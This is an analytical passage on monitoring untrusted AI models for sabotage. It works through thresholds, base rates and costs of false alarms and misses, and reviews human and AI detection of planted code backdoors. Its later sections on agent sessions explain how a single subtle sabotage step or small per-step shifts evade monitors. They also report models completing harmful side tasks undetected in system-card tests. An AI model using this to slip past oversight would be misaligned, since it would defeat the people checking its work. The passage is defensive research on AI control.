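Airport security is a more extreme case. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes a detector of plastic explosives that the US Federal Aviation Administration considered for luggage. It caught 95% of explosives and had a false alarm rate of 5%. The estimate for normal operation was 5 million false alarms for every true alarm, which implies roughly one bomb in 95 million bags. Swets and colleagues also complain that buyers of cockpit warning systems specified a high catch rate without specifying a false alarm rate, and that manufacturers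 readily built systems to that specification.

Tests of AI monitors can overstate precision because they include far more failures than real work does. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the agent runs in one test set were failures, and precision was close to 0.97 or above. A detector from that test, with a catch rate of 63% and a false alarm rate of 10%, would have a precision of 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did. At the running example's base rate of 0.1%, its precision would be about 0.006. The paper recommends setting the threshold according to how many alerts a team can handle.

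Another response is to delay acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long a company should wait before responding to an intrusion signal, since acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless. Waiting seems better suited to monitoring a user, whose continued activity provides new evidence, than to checking a finished piece of code, which provides none.

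### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

A company could also put a price on both kinds of error and choose the threshold that costs least on average. Suppose that flagging an honest submission costs F, and that missing a backdoor costs M more than catching it would. For a submission with score x, an audit is worthwhile if

P(harmful given x) × M > P(honest given x) × F.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the submission is harmful are the odds before monitoring multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which for the two normal curves is exp(dx − d²/2). The condition becomes

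exp(dx − d²/2) > β, where β = (odds of honest work) × F/M.

Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the threshold:

t = d/2 + ln(β)/d.

Landy derives this formula in *Signal Detection Theory*, and Swets and colleagues credit the general rule behind it to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954). OpenAI weighs similar costs in its rule for when an automated review comment is worth making.

The first term, d/2, is the point where the two curves cross. The second term raises the threshold when sabotage is rare or false alarms are harmful, and lowers it when misses are harmful. Because the second term is divided by d, it matters most when attacks are subtle.

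Suppose a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. With a base rate of 0.1%, β is 999/100, or about 10, and its natural logarithm is 2.3. The table gives total costs in units of one false alarm. With no monitoring, the ten missed backdoors would cost 1,000.

| Attack | Best threshold | False alarm rate | Catch rate | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 2.58 | 0.5% | 92% | 127 |
| Sneaky | 2.15 | 1.6% | 44% | 717 |
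| Near-indistinguishable | 4.85 | under 0.0001% | under 0.001% | 1,000 |

When attacks are nearly indistinguishable from honest submissions (d = 0.5), the best policy is to flag almost nothing. The company would audit an honest submission about once every three years. An audit is worthwhile only when a submission's score makes sabotage at least ten times as likely as before, and hardly any submission scores that high.

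At these prices, the best false alarm rate is at most 1.6% at any level of subtlety, and it peaks when d is about 2.1. More obvious attacks can be caught with fewer false alarms. With subtler attacks, accepting more false alarms wouldn't catch enough extra sabotage to be worthwhile.

Explicit thresholds at least keep decisions consistent. Swets and colleagues describe a US Air Force study in which 121 technicians used ultrasound to look for cracks in the same 149 metal specimens. Their false alarm rates ranged from 0 to almost 100%, so whether a part passed depended heavily on who inspected it.

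### When a miss could be catastrophic

A ratio of 100 is low for a backdoor. If a false alarm takes 20 minutes of an auditor's time, this ratio makes a miss equivalent to about 33 hours of that time, less than a working week. A serious security breach could easily do far more harm than that. The next table shows the best false alarm rate at higher ratios, with the catch rate in brackets.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Blatant | Sneaky | Near-indistinguishable |
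|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% (92%) | 1.6% (44%) | almost 0 (almost 0) |
| 1,000 | 2.3% (98%) | 16% (84%) | 40% (60%) |
| 10,000 | 7.7% (99.5%) | 56% (98%) | over 99.9% (over 99.9%) |

When attacks are nearly indistinguishable from harmless submissions, the scores carry so little information that the decision to audit depends almost entirely on whether an average submission is worth reading. One in 1,000 submissions is harmful, so the best policy changes from auditing almost nothing to auditing almost everything once a miss is well over 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

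The result for a ratio of 100 shows only that, if misses do that little harm, the company shouldn't spend auditors' time on this monitor's scores for near-indistinguishable attacks. The unflagged code is still unsafe, because it contains practically all the backdoors.

If a miss could be catastrophic, following the formula would require more auditing than any company can do. A company with 100 audits a week should still read the 100 highest scores, but it can use the formula to work out how bad a backdoor would have to be to justify more audits. With sneaky attacks, the submission at the cutoff has about a 1.4% chance of being harmful, so stopping there makes sense only if missing a backdoor is less bad than about 70 false alarms, or 23 hours of an auditor's time. A company that thinks a backdoor would be much worse than that needs more auditors, a better monitor, or a rule that keeps the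 untrusted model away from its most sensitive systems.

The formula also minimises an average, which is sensible for losses that a company can absorb and learn from. It is less sensible for a loss that would put the company out of business or do irreversible harm to other people, because there may be no later weeks to average it over. A company might reasonably spend more than the formula suggests to avoid such a loss, but the formula can't determine how much more.

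A developer needs to estimate the base rate however high the stakes are. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) argue that in science generally, how much evidence to demand depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, but nobody can work out the right amount without base rates. Landy describes airport baggage screening as difficult because missing a bomb is so bad that the threshold should be low, but bombs are so rare that it should be high.

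For AI sabotage, the base rate and the harm from a missed attack are both guesses. If either is wrong by a factor of ten, the best threshold moves by 2.3/d standard deviations, which is 0.6 for blatant attacks, 1.2 for sneaky ones and 4.6 for near-indistinguishable ones. The formula is therefore least reliable for the attacks that are hardest to catch.

When the cost of a miss is uncertain, the company should average the possible costs before it calculates a threshold. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, show that averaging the thresholds gives a different answer. Suppose a missed sneaky attack is equally likely to cost as much as 10 or 1,000 false alarms. The best thresholds for those costs are 3.3 and 1.0, and their average, 2.15, gives a false alarm rate of 1.6%. But the average cost is 505, for which the best threshold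 is 1.34, with a false alarm rate of 9%. Averaging the thresholds sets the threshold too high because it gives too little weight to the expensive misses.

### A threshold set from 500 honest samples

So far, we have assumed that the company knows exactly how honest scores are distributed. In practice, it has to estimate the distribution from a sample. Suppose it collects 500 submissions known to be honest, runs the monitor on them, and sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score, aiming for a false alarm rate of 1%.

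If scores don't tie, the share of all honest work that would score higher than a random honest submission is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of honest scores. With the threshold at the fifth-highest of 500 honest scores, the true false alarm rate is the fifth-smallest of 500 such shares, which follows a Beta(5, 496) distribution. *FARE* (2026) and *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) both show that, in general, a threshold at the r-th highest of m scores gives a false alarm rate that follows a Beta(r, m + 1 − r) distribution.

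The average of this distribution is almost exactly 1%, but there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between 0.4% and 1.8%. In the running example, that means between 39 and 182 honest submissions a week, or 13 to 61 hours of reading. The catch rate for sneaky attacks could range from 26% to 46%. Two companies with the same monitor and procedure could get very different results because they drew different samples.

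Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this problem using two normal curves separated by 2, the same separation as for sneaky attacks here. They drew 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 honest items, and set a threshold for each that kept the false alarm rate in the sample at or below 5%. The true rate was above 5% for about half the datasets. Cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the sample to check the estimate, didn't help.

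A company can reduce the risk of too many false alarms by using a higher-ranked score as the threshold. It chooses a limit α on the false alarm rate and an acceptable chance δ of exceeding it. If the threshold is the r-th highest of n honest scores, the chance that the true rate exceeds α is the chance that fewer than r of n independent items are false alarms when each has probability α. With n = 500, α = 1% and δ = 5%, the company has to use the second-highest score. The false alarm rate then averages 0.4%, and the typical catch rate for sneaky attacks falls from about 37% to about 26%. That is a lot of detection to give up if the company could cope with an occasional week of 180 flags.

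The method also needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) honest samples, which is 299 for these values. With fewer, even setting the threshold at the highest score in the sample doesn't give enough assurance.

More samples make the estimate more precise, but slowly, because precision depends on how many honest items lie above the threshold. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* notes that even with 1,600 samples, a target false alarm rate of 1% can become an actual rate above 1.5%. Under the Beta formula, the chance of that is about 3%, compared with 13% for 500 samples. A company would need roughly 7,000 honest samples to be 90% sure of an actual rate between 0.8% and 1.2%. *FARE* considers a target of 0.1% with 10,000 samples. Only ten items determine the threshold in that case, and the 90% range for the actual rate still runs from about 0.05% to 0.16%.

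A company with 10,000 submissions a week can correct this kind of error quickly. Nearly all the submissions it flags are honest, so a week of live work shows whether the false alarm rate is nearer 0.4% or 1.8%. The company can't check the catch rate the same way, because nobody sees the backdoors that pass.

Hidden sabotage in the supposedly honest sample can make the threshold too high. If the company drew its 500 samples from ordinary submissions, of which 0.1% were sabotaged, there would be a 39% chance that at least one sample was harmful. A blatant backdoor would probably score near the top and raise the threshold, so the monitor would miss more sabotage. The effect is small when the threshold is the fifth-highest score but considerable when it is the second-highest.

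Tied scores limit which false alarm rates a threshold can give, as do the rounded scores described earlier. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) reports a detector that gave 24 of 59,706 harmless items the same top score, so its false alarm rate could not fall between zero and 0.04%.

### When honest work changes

These error ranges hold only if future honest work resembles the sample. If a new model's honest code scores 0.3 standard deviations higher on average, a threshold of 2.33 flags 2.1% of it instead of 1%, and the auditors' workload roughly doubles.

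*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) gives a much larger example, from a test of guardrails that compare the text of AI agents' replies. One threshold raised no false alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. When the legitimate tasks changed, the same threshold flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. Bad luck in the original sample is very unlikely to explain this, since zero false alarms in 192 would usually mean a true rate below about 1.5%. Raising the threshold to this level had also cut detections for one model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19, and there were still too many false alarms. Both the wording of the requests and the format of the source material had changed, and the test couldn't separate their effects.

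*Beyond AUROC* warns of a similar problem for detectors of attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, because the curated harmless prompts developers use to set thresholds can differ greatly from what real users type. A more careful statistical method doesn't solve this mismatch. The company needs recent honest samples of the kind of work it monitors, and new ones whenever the model or the work changes.

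A company that always audits its 100 highest-scoring submissions avoids unexpected workloads, because the threshold moves with the scores. But it has to wait until the end of the week to know which submissions those are, or use last week's threshold and accept some error. A fixed quota can also hide a decline in the monitor's performance. If unusual honest code fills the top of the ranking, the staff will still read 100 submissions, but fewer of them will contain backdoors.

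## How hard are subtle backdoors to find in code?

Subtle backdoors are hard to find in code because honest programmers make the same kinds of mistake by accident. A monitor that scores code by how flawed it looks will therefore give a backdoor and an honest bug similar scores. In two experiments, reviewers given no special instructions missed between a third and nearly all of the planted security flaws, depending on the type. In a large recent test of AI models, the best model could tell a flawed function from its repaired version only about a quarter of the time.

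Suppose all ten backdoors in the week of 10,000 submissions rely on a mistake that 5% of honest submissions also contain. A reader who spots the mistake every time will flag the ten backdoors and about 500 honest submissions. If nothing else distinguishes the backdoors, staff who can audit only 100 submissions will have to pick from the 510 at random, and will audit about two of the backdoors.

### What a reviewer has to know

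The three levels of subtlety differ in how much a reviewer has to know before objecting. If the password-reset function accepts any link that ends in a fixed word, the backdoor is blatant, and a competent reviewer will object to the line responsible without opening another file.

The time-zone mismatch described earlier is a subtle backdoor. The function that checks the link and the code that writes the time each look correct on their own, and only someone who reads them together will see that expired links keep working.

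A reviewer would have to know the author's intent to object to a near-indistinguishable backdoor. Suppose an engineer's request didn't specify how long emailed links should stay valid, and the model chose a week. That would help an intruder who gets into an old mailbox, but programmers often choose generous limits for convenience, so a reviewer could read the whole program and find only a debatable choice.

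Many real security flaws can't be identified by reading only the function that contains them. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, took 300 functions that three popular research datasets label as vulnerable. Two security researchers read each function along with the change that repaired it, which took more than 150 hours. They concluded that only 151 of the functions had caused a security flaw, and that nobody could have confirmed any of the 151 from the function alone. One function in these datasets divides by a number that other code supplies, and crashes if the number is zero. This is a vulnerability only if some of that other code can send a zero.

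A reviewer who objected to every function that divides without checking for zero would raise many false alarms. Risse and colleagues point out that many safe functions would be vulnerable if other code called them differently.

### How often people find planted flaws

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 146 developers reviewed code with one of two planted flaws, each of which made the program trust input it should have checked. One flaw allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into an input field. The other let the program accept invalid quantities. The researchers then told the developers who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, and invited them to look again.

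Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 developers a 160-line code change with two flaws. The change wrote users' unencrypted passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. The researchers told 117 of the developers to look for security problems and gave the other 33 no special instructions.

| Planted flaw | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt |
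|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 65% (52 of 80) | 81% (65 of 80) |
| Unchecked quantity | 21% (14 of 66) | 32% (21 of 66) |
| Passwords in an error log | 3% (1 of 33) | 46% (54 of 117) |
| Outdated password protection | 21% (7 of 33) | 62% (73 of 117) |

In the first two rows, the right-hand column also includes the developers who found the flaw on their second look. The last two rows compare separate groups.

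SQL injection and the unchecked quantity have the same underlying cause, but developers were far more likely to recognise SQL injection, which is a famous attack. The gap remained even when developers paid more attention, as only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity found it after the warning, compared with 13 of the 28 who had missed SQL injection.

Braz and colleagues found that prompting developers raised the detection rate across both flaws from 12% to 54%, a four-and-a-half-fold increase. They report that prompted developers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. A security checklist made no significant further difference, even when the researchers tailored it to the flaws in the code. Developers who had no prompt often said they had been concentrating on other things or lacked the knowledge. One assumed that somebody else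 would do a separate security assessment.

Part of the gain from a prompt may come from reviewers being more willing to object. Every developer in these experiments reviewed flawed code, so the experiments couldn't measure false alarms on clean code. In the two-curve model, closer reading would raise d, while more willingness to object would only lower the threshold. Reviewers who report more real vulnerabilities also tend to report more false ones, so reviewers probably differ partly in their thresholds.

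Auditors in the running example know they are looking for sabotage, so the right-hand column is the better guide to how they would do. At those rates, they would find between one and three of the four backdoors that reach an auditor in a typical week. Specialists would probably do better than these volunteers. Two security engineers who tried the second exercise in advance found both flaws.

An AI review can narrow what human reviewers look at. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Developers who worked alone found a median of 50% of the problems. Those who started from a review by GPT-4 also found 50%, although GPT-4 had already pointed out 42% on average. They mostly commented on the places it had mentioned and added little. Most of the planted problems concerned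 code quality rather than security, but the same could easily happen to an auditor who reads the monitor's explanation first. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the automated review only after they have written their own.

Outside experiments, many developers hardly look for security problems. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions with AI assistants, in which only two participants caught security problems that nobody had mentioned. One noticed that the AI's code took a user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile.

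*SeRe* (2026) cites a finding that only 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, were about security. It also cites work by Yu and colleagues in which reviewers often missed SQL injection, the easiest flaw in the table. Real reviews are often longer than these exercises, and reviewers have other things to check, so catch rates in everyday work may be lower than in the experiments.

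### Telling a flawed function from its repaired version

The closest public measure of how well AI models detect nearly indistinguishable sabotage is a paired test. Each pair is a function with a security flaw and the same function after programmers repaired it, often by changing only a few lines. The model has to flag the flawed version and clear the repaired one, so a model that flags everything gets no pairs right.

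Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested seven widely used models on six collections of pairs. The models saw one function at a time, without the rest of the program, and got between 6% and 25% of pairs right. The table shows results for the largest test, which had 1,000 pairs. The last column uses the two-curve model to calculate the separation from the two flag rates, d = Φ⁻¹(flawed flagged) − Φ⁻¹(repaired flagged).

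| Model | Pairs right | Flawed versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged | Implied d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 78% | 57% | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 65% | 56% | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 71% | 55% | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 84% | 72% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 93% | 84% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10% | 51% | 45% | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% | 76% | 73% | 0.1 |

These separations are close to the 0.5 that the running example uses for near-indistinguishable attacks. At a 1% false alarm rate, even a d of 0.6 would give a catch rate of only about 4%. Repaired functions are an unusually hard comparison, though, because they still do the risky things that made the flaw possible. A monitor could probably separate the flawed versions from a company's ordinary code more easily. Newer models may also do better.

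The models usually gave the same verdict on the original and repaired versions of a function. Claude Opus 4.8 did so for 80% of pairs and GPT-5.2 for 87%. Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested 61 smaller open models. Of the 68 models in total, 64 gave matching verdicts more often than they would have if they had judged each version independently. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the verdict depends on the text the two versions share, so models flag a function that looks dangerous whether or not somebody has repaired it.

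This also explains why ranking models by the share of pairs they get right works poorly. Qwen3-8B, a small model, got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8, but it also got 11% of pairs backwards, compared with 2% for Opus. Flipping a coin for each function would get 25% of pairs right and 25% backwards. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference between the shares right and backwards was too small to distinguish from zero.

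The models' internal activity contained some evidence of the flaws that the models failed to use. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to rank the flawed version of the code above the repaired one. It was right for about 78% of pairs in which the two versions were nearly the same length. In the six models compared, the written verdicts were right for 50% to 57% of all pairs. The probe seems to have learned to recognise code that repairs add, such as an extra check. It was right only 55% of the time when the repair had removed code, so it might help against a backdoor that leaves out a check, but not much against other kinds.

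The pairs probably also lacked some of the evidence needed to judge them. If their flaws resemble those that Risse and colleagues examined, many depend on code outside the function, so even a perfect reader couldn't get every pair right. Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't measure how well people do on the same pairs.

*TREAT* (2025) conflicts sharply with their result, reporting that GPT-4.1 got 90.8% of pairs right on PrimeVul, a widely used collection. Cichoń and Dmitruk put the best earlier results at about 22% for a single model without special training and 64% for a system of several cooperating agents. The 90.8% is also hard to reconcile with *TREAT*'s own test of single functions, in which the most accurate model was right 69.5% of the time. A difference in set-up might explain the gap, since a model that saw both versions together could compare them. Until somebody explains it, the lower figures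 are safer to rely on because several separate tests support them.

Extra information can also mislead a model. In a preliminary test for *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) found that DeepSeek's chat model got 10 of 30 pairs right. It nearly always described the code correctly but misjudged what mattered. In the main experiment, they gave models notes from a code-analysis program and made some of the notes false. Notes that wrongly listed a missing check as present reduced detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes that wrongly listed a check as missing never reduced accuracy significantly, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

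Asking a model to verify each note separately, and then showing it which notes had failed, raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained less, and Liu and Gao couldn't rule out that its gain was due to chance. They didn't test explanations written by the code's author, but the untrusted model's explanation in the running example is also a set of unchecked assurances, so a monitor should probably verify it the same way.

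### From CriticGPT to OpenAI's code reviewer

CriticGPT, the forerunner of OpenAI's code reviewer, was a version of GPT-4 that the company trained to criticise code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code ChatGPT had written. The contractors could try each bug on an AI critic, and were supposed to keep only those it missed at least once in three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it still made the bugs noticeably harder for them and for AI critics to find.

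CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and also to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs. The researchers also trained models to detect whether someone had tampered with a piece of code, which is close to a trusted monitor's job. Small models did poorly, and performance improved steadily with size.

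Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but also reported more imaginary ones. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone, and caught about as many real ones. But the code samples were short, and CriticGPT couldn't look through a larger program.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the later system, which reviews every code submission at OpenAI. They want it to make the comments that maximise

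P(correct) × C_saved − C_check − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

Here C_saved is the cost that a correct comment avoids, C_check is the cost of a person checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the further damage from a wrong one. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, it is worth making when

p > (C_check + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm).

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 20, and catching a real bug now saves five hours later. The reviewer should comment if it is at least 9% sure. A comment that would save only one minute, such as one correcting a typo, isn't worth making even if it is certainly right. This is the decision rule from the previous section, with checking time counted separately.

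OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that interrupts them too often. This tradeoff is sensible for ordinary bugs, but a backdoor can do much more harm, so the same formula would justify flagging a suspected backdoor at a much lower probability. OpenAI prioritizes catching as many mistakes as possible over avoiding false alarms in the automated checks it uses while training models to write code.

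A code review tool that rarely comments can miss even well-known flaws. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025) tested GitHub's AI reviewer on seven collections of deliberately vulnerable code with hundreds of documented flaws, including SQL injection. The tool made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and style.

Trębacz and colleagues plot the trade-off between a reviewer's precision and its catch rate as a precision–recall curve. They moved along the curve by changing the reviewer's instructions, from reporting only the most certain and serious problems to reporting as much as possible. With access to the whole code repository, GPT-5.1-Codex had both higher precision and a higher catch rate than the earlier GPT-5.

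Such a curve measured on ordinary bugs doesn't apply to sabotage, because precision depends on the base rate. At a 1% false alarm rate, only 4% of the flags for sneaky backdoors in the running example are correct. If a fifth of submissions contained a bug that was equally easy to detect, 90% of the flags for it would be correct.

Many earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. When OpenAI let GPT-5 search the whole repository and run the code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Changing the threshold for flagging code can't do both, so the extra access must have made the reviewer better at distinguishing flawed code from sound code.

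The reviewer commented on 36% of the submissions written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. These shares are only a rough measure of precision, because authors may act on wrong comments and ignore good ones. The lower figure for Codex might reflect differences in the code, or a weakness that the reviewer and Codex share because they are the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code, but when they gave it less compute, its performance fell faster on Codex's.

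At the same rate, a reviewer would comment on 3,600 of the running example's 10,000 submissions, 36 times as many as the staff can audit. Honest code contains many real bugs, so many of the comments would be useful, but a comment on a backdoor would attract little notice among the others.

### Where accidental flaws are a poor stand-in

Most of the evidence above comes from accidental flaws, or from planted flaws that imitate them. Collections of known vulnerabilities leave out flaws that nobody has found, which are likely to include the subtlest. OpenAI's test of its reviewer with less computing power has the same bias, because it used only problems that people had already identified.

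A saboteur can also choose the kind of flaw that reviewers are worst at finding. In the experiments with developers, prompted reviewers found 81% of the SQL injections and 32% of the unchecked quantities. If the two flaws were equally common accidents, reviewers would find about 57% of them, but a saboteur who knew these figures would always use the unchecked quantity. McAleese and colleagues found that people had more trouble with planted bugs than with natural ones. Some of that difference comes from selection, because a person had already caught each natural bug.

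Other differences make sabotage easier to find. Unlike many accidental flaws, a backdoor has to be useful to the attacker, and it still has to pass the company's tests. That limits where it can go and gives reviewers a reason to concentrate on code that handles passwords or payments.

Repeated sabotage can also leave a statistical trace. If a certain mistake normally appears in honest code ten times a week and the count rises to twenty, chance is an unlikely explanation. But if the mistake normally appears 500 times a week, ten more would be within normal variation. To notice an increase, a company would have to find and count the mistakes, but it wouldn't have to prove that any single one was deliberate.

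Running a program can also reveal problems that reading it doesn't. In 2024, an engineer investigating unusually slow remote logins discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used on many Linux systems. A contributor who had spent about two years earning the project's trust had inserted it, and review hadn't stopped its release. One case can't show how often review fails, and undiscovered backdoors can't be counted. The case does support letting monitors run code and measure its behaviour, as OpenAI's reviewer can.

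A reviewer can get rid of a backdoor without recognising it as deliberate. If someone reports the time-zone mismatch as a bug and an engineer corrects it, expired links stop working. But the company would keep using the model that wrote the backdoor, and would have no particular reason to check the model's other submissions.

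## What changes when an agent acts over many steps?

An agent that works for hours gives a monitor more evidence, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. Adding up weak evidence from many steps can reveal sabotage that no single step would. This barely helps against an agent that does all its damage in one step out of 200.

### Single steps, the worst step or the whole trajectory

Suppose an engineer asks the untrusted model to move the password-reset service to a new server, and the model takes 200 steps. A step is one action, such as running a command or editing a file, and its result.

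The monitor can score each step as it happens, so the company can block a harmful command before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has an "auto mode" that works this way. A classifier checks each proposed action unless a rule already allows it. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

To decide whether a person should read the session, the company needs one score for the whole session. It can use the highest step score, which means flagging the session if any step exceeds the threshold.

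The company can also add up the scores of all the steps, or have the monitor read the full record and give a single score. Both methods use more of the evidence, but the verdict usually comes after the agent has finished.

### How false alarms add up

If the monitor wrongly flags a share f of honest steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n honest steps is

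1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a monitor flags 0.1% of honest steps, an honest session of 200 steps has an 18% chance of being flagged at least once. If the 10,000 weekly submissions in the running example were sessions of this length, the monitor would flag about 1,810 honest sessions a week, eighteen times as many as the staff can audit.

Some agent sessions are very long. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four security incidents in which its Claude models had worked for about 10 to 34 hours, and two of the runs took roughly 1,900 and 2,100 actions. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step has an 86% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 2,000 honest steps.

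A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate per step has an 18% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 20 independent steps. A false alarm rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is per step or per session.

To flag only 1% of honest 200-step sessions, the company has to reduce the false alarm rate to about 1 in 20,000 steps, which means raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.89. The monitor would catch a blatant backdoor 95% of the time if it were a separate submission, but only 55% of the time if it were one step among 200, and 35% if it were one among 2,000, even if the saboteur did nothing more to hide it.

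Requiring several flags is one way to reduce false alarms. Auto mode, for example, asks the user whether to continue only after its classifier has denied three actions in a row. If the classifier wrongly denied 1% of honest actions, independently, there would be an 87% chance of at least one denial in 200 honest steps but only about a 0.02% chance of three in a row.

### Adding up weak evidence

Some sabotage leaves a little evidence in each of many steps. An agent sabotaging a research project might choose a slightly worse setting in every experiment, and each choice would look like ordinary bad judgment.

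Suppose the sabotage raises the average score of every step by a small amount δ. Over n independent steps, the total score rises by nδ on average. The standard deviation of the total is only √n, because unusually high and low scores partly cancel out. The separation between sabotaged and honest sessions is therefore

nδ / √n = δ√n.

With 100 steps, each shifted by 0.2, the pooled separation is 2, the same as for a sneaky attack. At a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor would catch a single step about 2% of the time and the pooled record about 37% of the time. Pooling 200 steps raises the catch rate to 69%, and pooling 400 raises it to 95%.

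Adding up the scores is the best method here, by Neyman and Pearson's rule. For independent steps, the likelihood ratio of the whole trajectory is the product of the ratios of its steps. Its logarithm is δ × (total score) − nδ²/2, which increases with the total score.

Looking only at the most suspicious step ignores most of this evidence. If the company did this and set the threshold to flag 1% of honest 100-step sessions, it would catch only about 2% of the sabotaged ones.

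If the saboteur makes each step subtler, the monitor needs a much longer record to detect the sabotage. Catching 90% of such sessions at a 1% false alarm rate takes a separation of 3.6, which requires about (3.6/δ)² steps, where δ is the shift per step. That is about 52 steps for a shift of 0.5, 325 for a shift of 0.2 and 1,300 for a shift of 0.1. Halving the shift quadruples the number of steps the monitor needs, but it may also halve the damage per step.

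### One decisive step

Other sabotage needs only one step, such as switching off a security warning or copying a password to an outside server. In a 200-step task, the other 199 steps may be completely honest, and adding their scores to the total then adds only noise. If the sabotage step has separation d, the totals over n steps have a separation of only d/√n, which is 0.14 for a sneaky step among 200.

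The table compares the two rules for 200-step sessions, with the threshold set to flag 1% of honest sessions.

| Attack | Caught by worst step | Caught by total score |
|---|---|---|
| One blatant step (d = 4) | 55% | 2% |
| One sneaky step (d = 2) | 4% | 1% |
| One near-indistinguishable step (d = 0.5) | 1% | 1% |
| A shift of 0.2 in every step | 2% | 69% |

A company that doesn't know which kind of sabotage to expect could use both rules and split its audits between them. But neither rule flags sessions with a single sneaky or near-indistinguishable sabotage step much more often than it flags honest sessions.

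No cleverer way of combining the scores can change this much. Suppose the harmful step is equally likely to be any of the n steps. The catch rate is the false alarm rate f plus the covariance, in honest sessions, between the likelihood ratio and the decision to flag. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

catch rate ≤ f + √(f(1 − f)V), where V = (exp(d²) − 1)/n.

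V is the variance of the likelihood ratio in honest sessions. At a 1% false alarm rate and 200 steps, the monitor can catch at most about 6% of sneaky steps and 1.4% of near-indistinguishable ones. It would have caught 37% and 3% if those steps had been separate submissions.

Reading the whole record can still help, because the evidence of an attack may be spread across steps. If the agent creates the time-zone mismatch through two edits, in steps 12 and 140, a monitor has evidence of it only if it reads both steps together. Reading them together raises d for the harmful step itself, which adding up scores does not do.

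Real monitors that read whole trajectories have had mixed results. In Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage*, a benchmark from the time of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best monitor had an area under the ROC curve of 0.87 and had to flag more than one in five harmless cases to catch most of the sabotage. If the scores for harmless cases and sabotage follow normal distributions of equal width, that area implies that their means are 1.6 standard deviations apart and that the monitor would catch 23% of sabotage at a 1% false alarm rate. Both models and monitors have improved much since then.

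Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports two sets of tests, in which the model completed a harmful side task undetected in 16–17% and 13–22% of attempts. The *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Mythos 5 reported rates at or near zero when the monitor could read the model's reasoning. Anthropic takes the newer results as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor. According to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic judged that a further increase in the next model did not invalidate its safety arguments. The evidence from Mythos 5.1 does seem weak, because Anthropic changed the tests between the two cards and the rates include attempts in which the model failed at the side task. None of these figures is therefore the share of successful sabotage that the monitor missed.

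### When the steps are not independent

The gain from adding up scores depends on the steps being independent, and steps in the same session rarely are. An honest agent that spends a day working with encryption keys will get high suspicion scores all day. If a monitor's reading of the task is wrong in step 1, it will probably still be wrong in step 100.

Suppose any two steps in a session have scores with correlation ρ. The separation between the totals becomes

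δ√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)),

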